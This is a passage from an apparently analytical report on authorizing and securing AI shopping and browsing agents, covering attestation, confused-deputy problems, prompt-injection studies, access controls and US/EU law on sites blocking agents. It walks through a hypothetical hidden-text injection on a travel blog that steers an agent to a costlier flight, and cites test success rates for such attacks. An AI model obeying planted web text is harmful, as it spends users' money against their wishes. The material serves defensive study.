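If the clinic can believe the evidence, sites gain the power to refuse any software they haven't approved. People have already fought once over whether websites should have that power.

On May 8, 2023, *Intent to Prototype* (Wiser, 2023) announced that Google would build a trial version of Web Environment Integrity for Chrome on Android. A site could ask the browser for a signed token showing that the page was running in a trusted environment. The token would usually come from a service in the device's operating system. Google wanted to help sites detect fake users without the fingerprinting that also lets them track people.

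A user with a modified phone replied within days that the feature could lock legitimate users like them out of parts of the web. Wiser shared the concern and suggested a "holdback", in which Chrome would withhold the token on a random share of the devices that could provide one. Sites then could not refuse visitors without tokens, because they would lose too many ordinary Chrome users.

The holdback made it hard for a site to act on a missing token. Suppose that 50,000 of the shop's million visits are abusive and come without tokens, and that Chrome holds back tokens from 10% of the other 950,000. The shop then receives 145,000 visits without tokens, about two-thirds of them legitimate. If the shop refuses them all, it loses 95,000 legitimate visits, but if it accepts them, an abuser can get in by not sending a token. Wiser acknowledged that bad actors could hide in the holdback, and reported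 that anti-fraud companies expected it to reduce the benefit.

*WEI?*, by the digital-rights group EFF, objected that many sites would accept losing a small percentage of visitors, or would tell people to reset their browsers until they got a token. If visitors had an independent 10% chance of being denied a token on each try, only 1% would still lack one after one reset. EFF also thought Google had an incentive to set the denial rate too low, because its advertising business would benefit from more verified clicks.

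Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had worked on Chrome. Rick Byers asked in the same discussion what the plan would mean for someone building a new browser, since new browsers have always imitated established ones. Byers also pointed out that someone could attach an AI-controlled keyboard and mouse to a fully attested device. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, asked Google to retract the proposal.

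Byers's hypothetical is now everyday software, except that a local agent needs no special keyboard. If Chrome's token attested only to the browser and the device, Ana's local agent could get one, as it can with Apple's Private Access Tokens. If the token also attested that no automation was in use, a site that required it would block her agent along with the spammers' scripts.

At a web standards meeting in September 2023, Google's presenter said the holdback hadn't gone far enough and the company was stopping work on the proposal for the web, according to W3C's *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting* (2023). On November 2, Google's *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) confirmed that the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. Google planned to pilot a narrower version for video and audio embedded in Android apps.

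### Would attesting agents shut out people's own software?

Omega and the system by Jin and colleagues are both mainly meant to let users check the agent that serves them. If Ana can confirm that her agent's operator runs the software it advertises, she gains some control and nobody loses access, so this use avoids the problem that Web Environment Integrity raised. That problem arises when sites demand the same evidence before they serve an agent.

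Suppose Ana runs an open-source agent on her laptop and changes one line so that it never buys from a shop she dislikes. The program has a new hash, which is on nobody's list. A site that accepts only listed agents will refuse hers, although the change does the site no harm. If the site accepts any hash, it will admit Ana's agent, but also agents that have been edited to send spam.

Nobody could list every legitimate combination either. An agent with 20 add-ons, each with three versions in use, has 3²⁰ possible configurations, or about 3.5 billion. A verifier could measure each add-on separately and keep a list of only 60 hashes, but that list wouldn't include an add-on Ana wrote herself. Large operators would have much less trouble because they run the same software for millions of customers and can register each new version.

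Attestation would also give sites information about Ana's laptop. RFC 9334 warns that evidence can reveal a lot about a device and its users, including weak firmware that an attacker could target. At present her browser can withhold such details or give false ones, a freedom EFF wanted to protect.

The Internet Architecture Board (IAB, 2023), which advises the IETF, proposed a reasonable limit on attestation. It called attestation a valuable security measure for services that intentionally restrict access, especially alongside a user login, but inappropriate for services open to everyone. If an open service uses attestation against abuse, the IAB wanted it to have a clear fallback for visitors who can't provide it. The IAB also preferred signals about a user's authenticity, such as evidence that a person is involved, to proof of which software they run.

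Ana's clinic fits the first category. It already limits each record to one patient, but a leak could do lasting harm, and nothing could make the operator forget what it had read. An attested enclave addresses that risk. A kettle shop gains much less from attestation, because it can enforce its own prices and order limits whatever software Ana uses. If the shop is mainly worried about one party making thousands of requests, Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that a limit on each user's requests would be enough. PACT's anonymous tokens could enforce that limit whatever code her agent ran.

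Under this compromise, "high-stakes" can come to cover almost anything, because a company that can easily add a check has little reason to ask whether it needs one. In July 2023, a participant in the discussion Wiser had started complained that Android's device check already kept modified phones out of most banking apps, and even out of the McDonald's app. This is one person's account, but it suggests that companies already use such checks for low-stakes transactions like ordering food.

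A fallback would limit the harm when a service restricts too many agents. If the clinic doesn't recognize Ana's home-made agent, it could let the agent book appointments but have Ana log in herself to read her test results. This would be less convenient for her, but she wouldn't have to replace her software to see them.

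## What stops an authorized agent from being misused?

An agent can run the right software, hold a valid token and still do something its principal didn't want, because someone else has influenced how it uses its authority. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) introduced the term in its title with a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write files in a system folder so that it could save statistics on its own use. The folder also held the billing records. Users could choose which file the compiler wrote its debugging notes to, and one user entered the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing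 records.

Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the company's permission to save statistics and the user's permission to save debugging notes, but no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. Under that design, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user didn't have.

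### A hostile page and a $396 flight

Language models have a harder version of this problem, because Ana's instructions and the web pages her agent reads reach the model as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection, which exploits this, with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can reliably stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

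Ana's agent has permission to buy one flight to Chicago for up to $400 before 10:30. Suppose the airline offers a nonstop flight at 7:15 for $372 and one with a long stopover for $396. Before choosing, the agent reads a travel blog whose owner earns money by promoting the second flight. The blog contains text, invisible to human readers, saying that the airline has withdrawn the 7:15 and that AI assistants should book the other flight, so the agent books it.

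The request passes the airline's checks. It comes from the agent Ana authorized and is signed with the right key. The token hasn't expired, it permits one flight, and the $396 price is under the $400 limit. If the agent runs in an attested enclave, its software also matches the expected version, because the attacker changed only a web page.

Hardy's capabilities wouldn't help either. Ana's token already works rather like a capability, because it both specifies what the agent may buy and grants permission to buy it. The token would stop the blog from making the agent cancel her other trips, but it permits both flights, and the attack only changes which one the agent picks.

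The spending limit still protects Ana from a larger loss. She has overpaid by $24 for a worse trip, and she would lose $396 if the ticket turned out to be useless and non-refundable. With her password and an uncapped card, the agent might have bought a $4,000 seat. But a limit on each purchase doesn't limit what attackers can take across many travellers. Steering 10,000 travellers to flights that cost $24 more would cost them $240,000, with every purchase within its limit. Ana could narrow the token, for example to nonstop flights, and the airline could then refuse the $396 ticket, but she would have to think of each preference beforehand.

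### How often do these attacks work?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested something close to Ana's case. They planted hostile text in the reviews, ratings and product details of a test shop, then sent in two browsing agents, each running on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the four combinations, the attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs. Text promoting the kind of product the user wanted succeeded 71% of the time with one agent and 79% with the other, while text promoting a different kind succeeded about 30% of the time. Attacks of the first type disrupted the user's own task in only 8% to 13% of runs, so the most successful attacks were also the ones the user was least likely to notice.

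Persuasion can work as well as orders. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), planted claims such as "Athletes choose premium" led an agent to choose sportswear for $49.99 when the cheapest option it had seen cost $13.71. An ordinary scam may be enough to mislead an agent. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine models made a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models fell for a plainly fake offer on 37% of the trips, and only Claude Opus avoided it every time.

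Browser agents already on the market vary widely in how easily a poisoned page can steer them. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) showed browser agents a poisoned review page and asked each for a recommendation 20 times. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's listing every time, Perplexity's Comet 60% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex browser 20% of the time.

Attackers have also planted prompt injections on live sites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 32,000 injections from live sites and tested seven models on 1,024 tasks. The unmodified injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When a program revised each injection in response to the model's behaviour,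 for up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five.

The revised attacks succeeded less often when the agent had to change something (8% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5) than when it only had to give a wrong answer. This is only slightly reassuring for Ana, because her agent was already going to buy a flight and the blog only had to mislead it about which one.

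Some companies report much better results from their own tests. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5. But *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic said the agent was working as designed. A good score for one product is weak evidence about another. Low success rates also matter at scale, and Anthropic has described a 1% rate as "meaningful risk". If each of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users faced one attack a year, a 1% rate would mean 25,000 successful attacks a year.

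### Assuming the model is already hijacked

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ask whether the system around an agent can contain the damage when an attacker completely controls what the agent's model writes. They assume the attacker can also copy and resend network traffic and steal credentials from a compromised agent or tool, but can't break cryptography. They also assume that the systems that issue tokens and check requests work correctly, and that every program has proved its workload identity.

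They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquires permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access. They set five security goals, which the table applies to Ana's flight.

| Security goal | Does the $396 purchase violate it? |
|---|---|
| A hijacked agent can't exceed the authority it received | No, Ana allowed one flight for up to $400 |
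| Each hand-over can only narrow that authority | No, the sub-agent could only search |
| A stolen credential doesn't work for another program | No, nobody stole one |
| Someone can promptly cancel a compromised agent's authority | No, Ana could have cancelled but had no reason to |
| Every privileged action is traceable to a chain of delegation | No, the records correctly show Ana and her agent |

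A system could meet all five goals and still sell Ana the wrong ticket. The list of threats includes the confused deputy, but the goals rule it out only when the misuse goes beyond what the principal allowed.

Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from these goals. The most important is that something other than the model decides what the agent may do. None of the nine standards and tools they reviewed, including OAuth, token exchange, SPIFFE and DPoP, meets all eight by itself.

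Dantuluri and Sundi then compared three toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) with MCP's authorization rules. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. By default, the toolkits prevented none of the four threats. MCP partially protected against stolen tokens, because each token works at only one server, but didn't prevent the other three threats. The toolkits aren't presented as authorization systems, so preventing these threats is mostly left to developers, who may not do it. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication.

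One proposed solution is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At each hand-over, it issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving program's workload identity. It also checks every tool call without consulting the model.

| Test of the broker | Result |
|---|---|
| The four threats | Blocked all four, while a typical set-up blocked none |
| 11 attacks on the broker's own design | Resisted all 11 |
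| 200,000 forged tokens | Accepted none |
| 2,000 random scenarios with a compromised sub-agent and 8,100 possible actions | The sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it held a broad token |
| Speed | 2.6 millionths of a second per decision |

The most useful finding is that the possible damage depends on the size of the task, not the size of the system. The gap between 1.5 and 8,100 means little because Dantuluri and Sundi chose how many actions to simulate. The rejection of random forgeries is mainly evidence that the code works, since any correctly built signature check should reject them.

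These tests didn't use a language model, so they don't measure how often narrow permissions would interrupt useful work. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

The broker's protection against stolen tokens depends on attackers being unable to present the victim's workload identity. In one test, the attacker could, and the stolen token worked. A company can check identities on its own machines, but an airline dealing with an outside agent has to rely on the agent's operator for part of the protection. The airline can check that the agent holds the right key, while the operator has to keep that key away from other programs.

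### Controls outside the model

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys many other systems that restrict agents from outside the model. Progent checks each tool call and its details against a policy, and requires approval for any change that widens the policy. It could stop Ana's agent from sending emails when its task is to book a flight. ToolFence also checks where the values in a call came from, so it could refuse a flight number that appeared only on a blog. But the airline itself listed the $396 flight, so checking the source of the flight number would find nothing wrong.

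CaMeL separates planning from the processing of untrusted data. It would turn Ana's request into a plan before reading any web pages, then track which values depended on those pages. Text on the blog couldn't add a step to the plan, but it could still supply false facts for an existing step. The plan could prevent this by using only the airline's search results to choose a flight. The agent would then buy the 7:15, but it could no longer use reviews to avoid a flight that is often late.

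In a design called SUDP, the user approves a standardized description of an operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials where the model can't access them, and carries out only an operation that matches the description. If Ana has approved the 7:15 flight for $372, the custodian will buy only that flight, but if she has approved any flight under $400, it will buy whichever such flight the agent requests.

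A system can also reduce an agent's authority when there is less reason to trust it. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owner has tested and allowed to trade alone under normal conditions. A severe market disruption makes those tests less relevant, so the system lowers the agent's limits or requires a person to approve each trade. Each change of authority gets a new version number. If an order approved under version 41 is still queued when version 42 takes effect, the system rejects it. Shajari tested this only on simulated trading.

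David C relays a stricter rule, under which a model that reads text from someone keeps only the privileges that person would have. Ana's agent would lose the right to buy as soon as it opened the blog. The rule would have stopped the attack, but it would also stop most shopping by agents, since comparing products usually involves reading strangers' pages. A sub-agent with no right to buy could read the blog instead, but its report might include the false claim.

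### What filtering costs

Operators also try to keep hostile text from influencing the model. Anthropic reported that new safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension from 8.0% to 1.4%. Safeguards helped less when Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

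A filter that blocks suspicious pages also blocks some harmless ones. Chen and colleagues measured this with pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection. The table uses their results for HTML pages. The second column is calculated from their reported accuracy, and the last column assumes that false alarms on different pages are independent.

| Filter | Attacks missed | Harmless pages flagged | Errands of 20 harmless pages with a false alarm |
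|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model trained for the job | 2% | 1.4% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 20% | 4% | 56% |

A GPT-6 Astra filter that stopped the agent at every alarm would interrupt nearly every errand of this length. BrowseSafe-Guard does much better, but Chen and colleagues trained it on pages from the same collection, so it may do worse on other pages.

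A model can also follow an attack it can recognize. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged it as an attack in a separate test. This is a good reason to run the filter as a separate step instead of relying on the agent to notice.

### Problems that remain open

Zhou and Zhang identify five areas that need more research, including planning. An agent often can't tell which permissions it needs until it has done some searching, so they suggest authorizing a limited search first. They also suggest having agents compare plans by the access each requires. For example, an agent could find Ana's frequent-flyer number by searching her email or by asking her, and asking exposes much less information.

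When an agent summarizes what it has read, its notes can omit who said what. "The 7:15 has been withdrawn" is useful if it came from the airline and suspicious if it came from a blog. Tools can also have effects that their descriptions leave out. A booking tool might start sharing Ana's details with a hotel chain without any visible change to how agents use it.

Errors are harder to recover from with agents than with ordinary software. Suppose Ana's agent orders a flight and the connection drops before the airline replies, so neither she nor the agent knows whether she has a ticket. An ordinary program would resend the order with the same reference number, and the airline could ignore the duplicate. An agent might instead order a different flight under a new number, leaving Ana with two tickets. The system should therefore count the first purchase against her spending limit until the airline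 says it failed. Cancelling the agent's token wouldn't settle whether she has a ticket, because the airline may already be processing the order.

The fifth area is testing. A successful run doesn't reveal permissions that the agent held but never used, and an attacker could use them later. Zhou and Zhang propose benchmarks that measure this unused authority and introduce timeouts, cancelled permissions and simultaneous requests during tests.

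### What does human approval catch?

The airline could ask Ana to approve the booking on her phone before charging her. She would see a $396 flight with a long stopover and might refuse it. But if the agent had already told her that the 7:15 was withdrawn, she might well accept. Users can catch only the problems that the approval screen lets them see, and this one wouldn't show the better flight. The airline could fix that by listing its cheapest flights next to the one the agent chose.

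Ana's approval also has to reach the airline without going through the model. In another *AgentLAB* attack, planted text contained fake evidence of the user's consent and an invented compliance procedure. The text led an agent that was only supposed to read a web page to run unauthorized commands in Slack, a workplace chat service.

Approval works badly when people stop reading the requests. In the study of Android permissions, only 17% of people looked at them. If the same were true of flight approvals, 83% of bad bookings would get through even if everyone who looked caught the problem. Ana would probably look harder at a $396 charge, but perhaps not if it were the fiftieth request that day. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related actions into one request and asking again only when the agent needs something new. People would have fewer requests to read, but each broader approval would also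 let an attacker do more before the user is asked again.

### What do logs catch?

A log can help detect an attack and work out what happened, but it doesn't stop an action by itself. David C recommends recording the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He also suggests watching for failed calls, because attackers usually have to refine their methods. Watching for failed calls works less well for mass-market agents, because an attacker can practise on their own account, where the failed attempts never appear in Ana's logs or the airline's.

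Ibrahim and Li argue that preventing all misuse of agents is impractical, which makes detection and accountability essential. How much these help depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. If Ana notices the stopover that evening and the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, she can get her money back. If an agent sends her medical results to a stranger, even a perfect log can't undo the disclosure. Narrow permissions and a separate approval are worth much more effort in the second case.

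A log can also make the wrong party look responsible. The airline's records correctly show that Ana authorized the agent and that it stayed within her limit, and the airline could cite them to refuse a refund. The agent's operator could show the blog's part in the purchase only if it had saved the page as the agent received it, including the hidden text, because the blog's owner could delete that text the next day. The operator may be reluctant to produce this evidence, since it would also show that a blog had fooled its agent.

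## Can a website lawfully refuse an agent its user has chosen?

A shop may not want Ana's agent even if it follows her instructions perfectly. Agents skip advertisements and suggested extras, and customers may blame the shop when an agent buys the wrong thing. Ana may feel that she should decide how to use her own account. US courts have begun to address this disagreement in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a lawsuit about Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in local agent called the Assistant.

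An unwanted agent's visit might be a computer crime or break the site's terms of service, and the site might be free to block the agent by technical means. These are separate legal issues, and the rulings in Amazon's case have so far dealt only with computer crime.

### From the complaint to the injunction

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it didn't want Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to Amazon, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours. Comet's user-agent string also didn't mention the Assistant, so Amazon couldn't use the string to recognize and block it.

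Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law, the CDAFA. The complaint argued that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon said publicly that services which buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity replied that customers have a right to hire an assistant, Payments Dive reported. It also accused Amazon of protecting its income from advertising and upselling.

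Neither comparison is very close. A delivery app advertises a restaurant's menu to the public, while Comet visits Amazon only when a user sends it there. But a shop can usually turn away a customer's human assistant, so calling the agent an assistant doesn't show that Amazon must let it in.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a lawsuit continues. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had collected. It never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused it eight days later.

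### The earlier cases

Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that combined people's contacts and messages from several social networks. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, and it used that access to send promotional messages. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP addresses, but Power switched to new ones and carried on.

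The court held that Power violated the CFAA once it ignored the letter, because it needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and then walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank can ban that visitor even though the friend gave permission to open the box. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* reads the March injunction as extending this principle to AI agents.

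The other side had a more recent case from a higher court, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he could access for his job. The Supreme Court held that this didn't violate the CFAA, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reasons. The Court described the test as whether the gates to a system are up or down for a particular person, and it took "access" to mean entering a system or part of one.

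A year later the Ninth Circuit applied this to hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, and concluded that a page open to anyone with a browser has no gate, so visiting it probably can't be unauthorized. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), joined by Mozilla and three others, argued that the same applied to Amazon, since most of its pages are public. That argument is persuasive for an agent comparing kettles, but less so for one that opens Ana's order history or pays with her stored card.

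EFF also argued that only someone who gets around an authentication gate can violate this part of the law. *Van Buren* doesn't quite establish that, because the Supreme Court left open in a footnote whether a gate has to be technical or could also be a rule in a contract or policy.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. The judges thought Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity had accessed anything. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out how they reached that conclusion:

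1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one who accesses Amazon.
2. To access a computer is to enter it, as in *Van Buren*.
3. When someone uses the Assistant to shop, the browser on their own machine requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.
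4. The user is therefore the one who enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

The claim under California law failed for the same reason. The CDAFA defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, but the judges held that it still applies to the person who causes the access.

Step 1 establishes less than it seems to. A crowbar isn't a person either, but a burglar who uses one has still broken in. The important question is who was using the tool. Ana tells the Assistant to find a kettle, but Perplexity's servers determine which button it presses next, so there is some case for treating both Ana and Perplexity as the user. The judges held that receiving screenshots and returning instructions doesn't by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers.

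The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on an article by McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, expects this to cause trouble. Goldman expects that courts will have to examine exactly what each agent's provider does, and that a provider that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" will become the one responsible. Goldman compares the case with Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, which in Goldman's reading supplied ticket brokers with software and then helped them run it. If the brokers were the ones acting, it isn't obvious why Ticketmaster could win.

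The judges also read the law narrowly because the CFAA is a criminal statute, and under the rule of lenity courts resolve real ambiguity in such statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon had violated the CFAA, its users might have committed a crime by helping. The judges doubted that Congress wanted to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

Civil liberties groups had raised the same concern. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned that journalists and researchers use automated tools that resemble Comet. EFF gave the example of ProPublica, whose reporters used a program posing as an ordinary shopper to show that Amazon's rankings hid the best deals from many customers. EFF added that a site with power over browsing tools could forbid password managers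 and screen readers. These are good reasons not to make it a crime to use software a site's owner objects to, but they don't show that the owner should have no remedy at all.

Amazon also had weak evidence that it would suffer harm money couldn't repair. It argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, but the judges thought users would blame the Assistant they had chosen. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges also found Amazon's evidence of cybersecurity risks limited.

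The claim failed on access, so the judges didn't need to decide whose permission counts. *Power Ventures* is still the law in the Ninth Circuit. The judges also only predicted who would win, based on the evidence so far, and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" and that the judges had ignored the lower court's findings of fact and an earlier Ninth Circuit decision (MLex, 2026). The court denied the request on September 10.

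Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that now relies on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the evidence showed that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's directly, the August ruling would lose its factual basis.

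### When the agent runs on the operator's computers

A hosted agent's requests go straight from the operator's computer to the shop's, so it lacks the feature that helped Perplexity most, which was relaying requests through the customer's computer. Power Ventures worked similarly to a hosted agent, and the judges distinguished that case partly because Power's own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* advises developers that agents carry more legal risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay.

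The operator of a hosted agent could still argue that Ana is like the customers of Cablevision, a cable company that let them record television programmes on its machines instead of at home. In 2008 another appeals court held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy, although Cablevision owned the recorder. But an agent chooses most of its own steps, unlike a recorder, which doesn't decide which programmes to record.

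The page matters as well as the computer. Putting the Ninth Circuit's cases together gives roughly this picture:

| Agent and page | Could its operator be liable under the CFAA? |
|---|---|
| Local agent, public page | Very unlikely: the user does the accessing, and there is no gate |
| Local agent, logged-in account | Unlikely if it works as the judges understood Comet to work |
| Hosted agent, public page | Probably not: the operator may be accessing the site, but there is no gate |
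| Hosted agent, logged-in account | Quite possibly, especially after a letter telling it to stop |

It would be odd for liability under the CFAA, a hacking law, to depend on whether an agent runs locally or is hosted. Ana could give both kinds of agent the same instruction, and both could buy the same kettle from the same account, yet only one operator would risk liability. The distinction makes more sense from the shop's side, since a hosted agent's operator may hold many customers' sessions on its own machines, but the CFAA is a blunt way to deal with that risk.

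Courts outside the Ninth Circuit aren't bound by its rulings, and an operator can also be liable for someone else's access. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* describes a Delaware case in which Ryanair sued the travel company Booking over data collected from the part of Ryanair's site that required a login. Booking argued that it hadn't accessed the site itself, but the judge ruled that a company that directs or induces someone else's violation may be liable for it. A jury found for Ryanair in 2024. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't proved $5,000 of loss. This theory of liability is harder to apply to Perplexity because Booking had worked through outside vendors, while Comet's users are Amazon's own customers. If those customers may enter their own accounts, Perplexity isn't inducing a violation.

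### Breaking the site's terms

In a footnote to the August opinion, the judges said Amazon could still use its terms of service to regulate its customers' access. If the terms ban agents and Ana agreed to them when she opened her account, she breaks a contract by sending one, even though she commits no crime.

hiQ's later history shows how much this can matter. After its success on the CFAA, the district court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that hiQ ended up accepting a permanent injunction and a $500,000 judgment.

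A contract binds only those who agree to it, so a website's terms are weaker against visitors who never log in. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms didn't stop Bright Data, a data-collection company, from copying public pages while logged out. But under a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract for its user even if no person reads the terms, so a user whose agent ticks "I agree" is probably bound.

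A shop has little reason to sue Ana. She is a customer, and the shop loses perhaps a few cents of advertising revenue when her agent buys a kettle. Closing her account would be easier, but it would also drive her away. Amazon apparently suspended some Comet users' accounts and then reversed the decision. IAPP suggests that acting against users may nevertheless be the more legally appropriate remedy, because people are generally responsible for what their agents do.

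The shop would rather sue the agent's operator, which may not have agreed to the shop's terms. The shop could claim that the operator induced customers to break their contracts, competed unfairly, or committed trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property. A trespass claim probably requires more harm than a typical agent causes. In 2000 eBay won an injunction against Bidder's Edge, an auction-comparison site whose software made about 100,000 requests a day. But in 2003 California's supreme court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails hadn't damaged or slowed the company's computers.

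Goldman sees no easy answer. If any site could ban tools in its terms, people would risk legal trouble whenever they didn't read those terms. But denying sites that power would mean disregarding a wish that Amazon has expressed very clearly.

### Blocking the agent

The August ruling meant that Amazon couldn't use a court order to keep Comet out while the lawsuit continued, but it didn't require Amazon to serve Comet. The owner of a private site in the US may generally refuse software they don't like. Amazon used technical measures to block Meta's Muse on September 20, without asking a court.

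There are exceptions to a website's right to refuse. In 2017 a judge ordered LinkedIn to remove technical barriers that blocked hiQ from public profiles, because hiQ's business depended on those profiles and LinkedIn might have been interfering with hiQ's contracts with its customers. The appeals court upheld the order twice before hiQ lost on other grounds. Disability law might also protect people who can practically use a site only through an agent, although a court would have to consider what alternatives the site offered.

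Competition law may also limit a website's right to refuse an agent. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and EFF warned that large companies would use hacking law to shut out rivals. But US law rarely forces a company to deal with a competitor. The EU's Digital Markets Act is stricter with the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, and lets customers authorize another company to receive their account data continuously and free of charge. Ana could use that rule to let an agent see her Amazon orders, but the rule doesn't give the agent a right to place new ones.

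Getting past a block can create separate liability. Since 2016 a federal law has banned software that evades purchase limits on ticket sites. In the RMG case, the judge thought Ticketmaster was likely to win, partly under a copyright rule against tools that get around technical controls, including the CAPTCHA in that case. Amazon alleges that Perplexity evaded its barrier within a day. An operator accused of this can't safely assume that a favourable ruling on "access" protects it.

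### Does an agent have to say what it is?

Neither US nor EU law seems to contain a general duty for an agent to tell a website that it is software. Existing disclosure laws mainly protect people from being fooled by machines. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. It doesn't seem to cover Ana's agent, which isn't persuading anyone to buy a kettle. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but that duty doesn't appear to extend to a shop's server.

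A site's terms can still require agents to identify themselves. Amazon says it requires all agents to act transparently in its store, and it told GeekWire that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. As with signed requests, identifying an agent may only get it blocked, so a legal duty to identify would, on its own, mostly make agents easier to refuse.

### What the EU did about banks

European banks had a similar dispute years earlier. Companies such as Germany's Sofort let people pay online shops by bank transfer. Customers gave Sofort their online-banking logins, and its software logged in as them and made the payments. German banks' terms forbade customers from sharing their login details in this way until the country's competition authority ruled in 2016 that those terms were illegal.

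The EU then made banks admit such companies, through its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which applied from January 2018. More detailed security rules followed in September 2019. Together they work like this:

1. The company gets a licence or registration from a national regulator, and carries insurance if it starts payments or collects account information.
2. It identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate that names the company, its regulator and the services it may provide.
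3. The customer consents, and usually confirms their identity with the bank. For an online payment, this confirmation works only for one amount and one payee.
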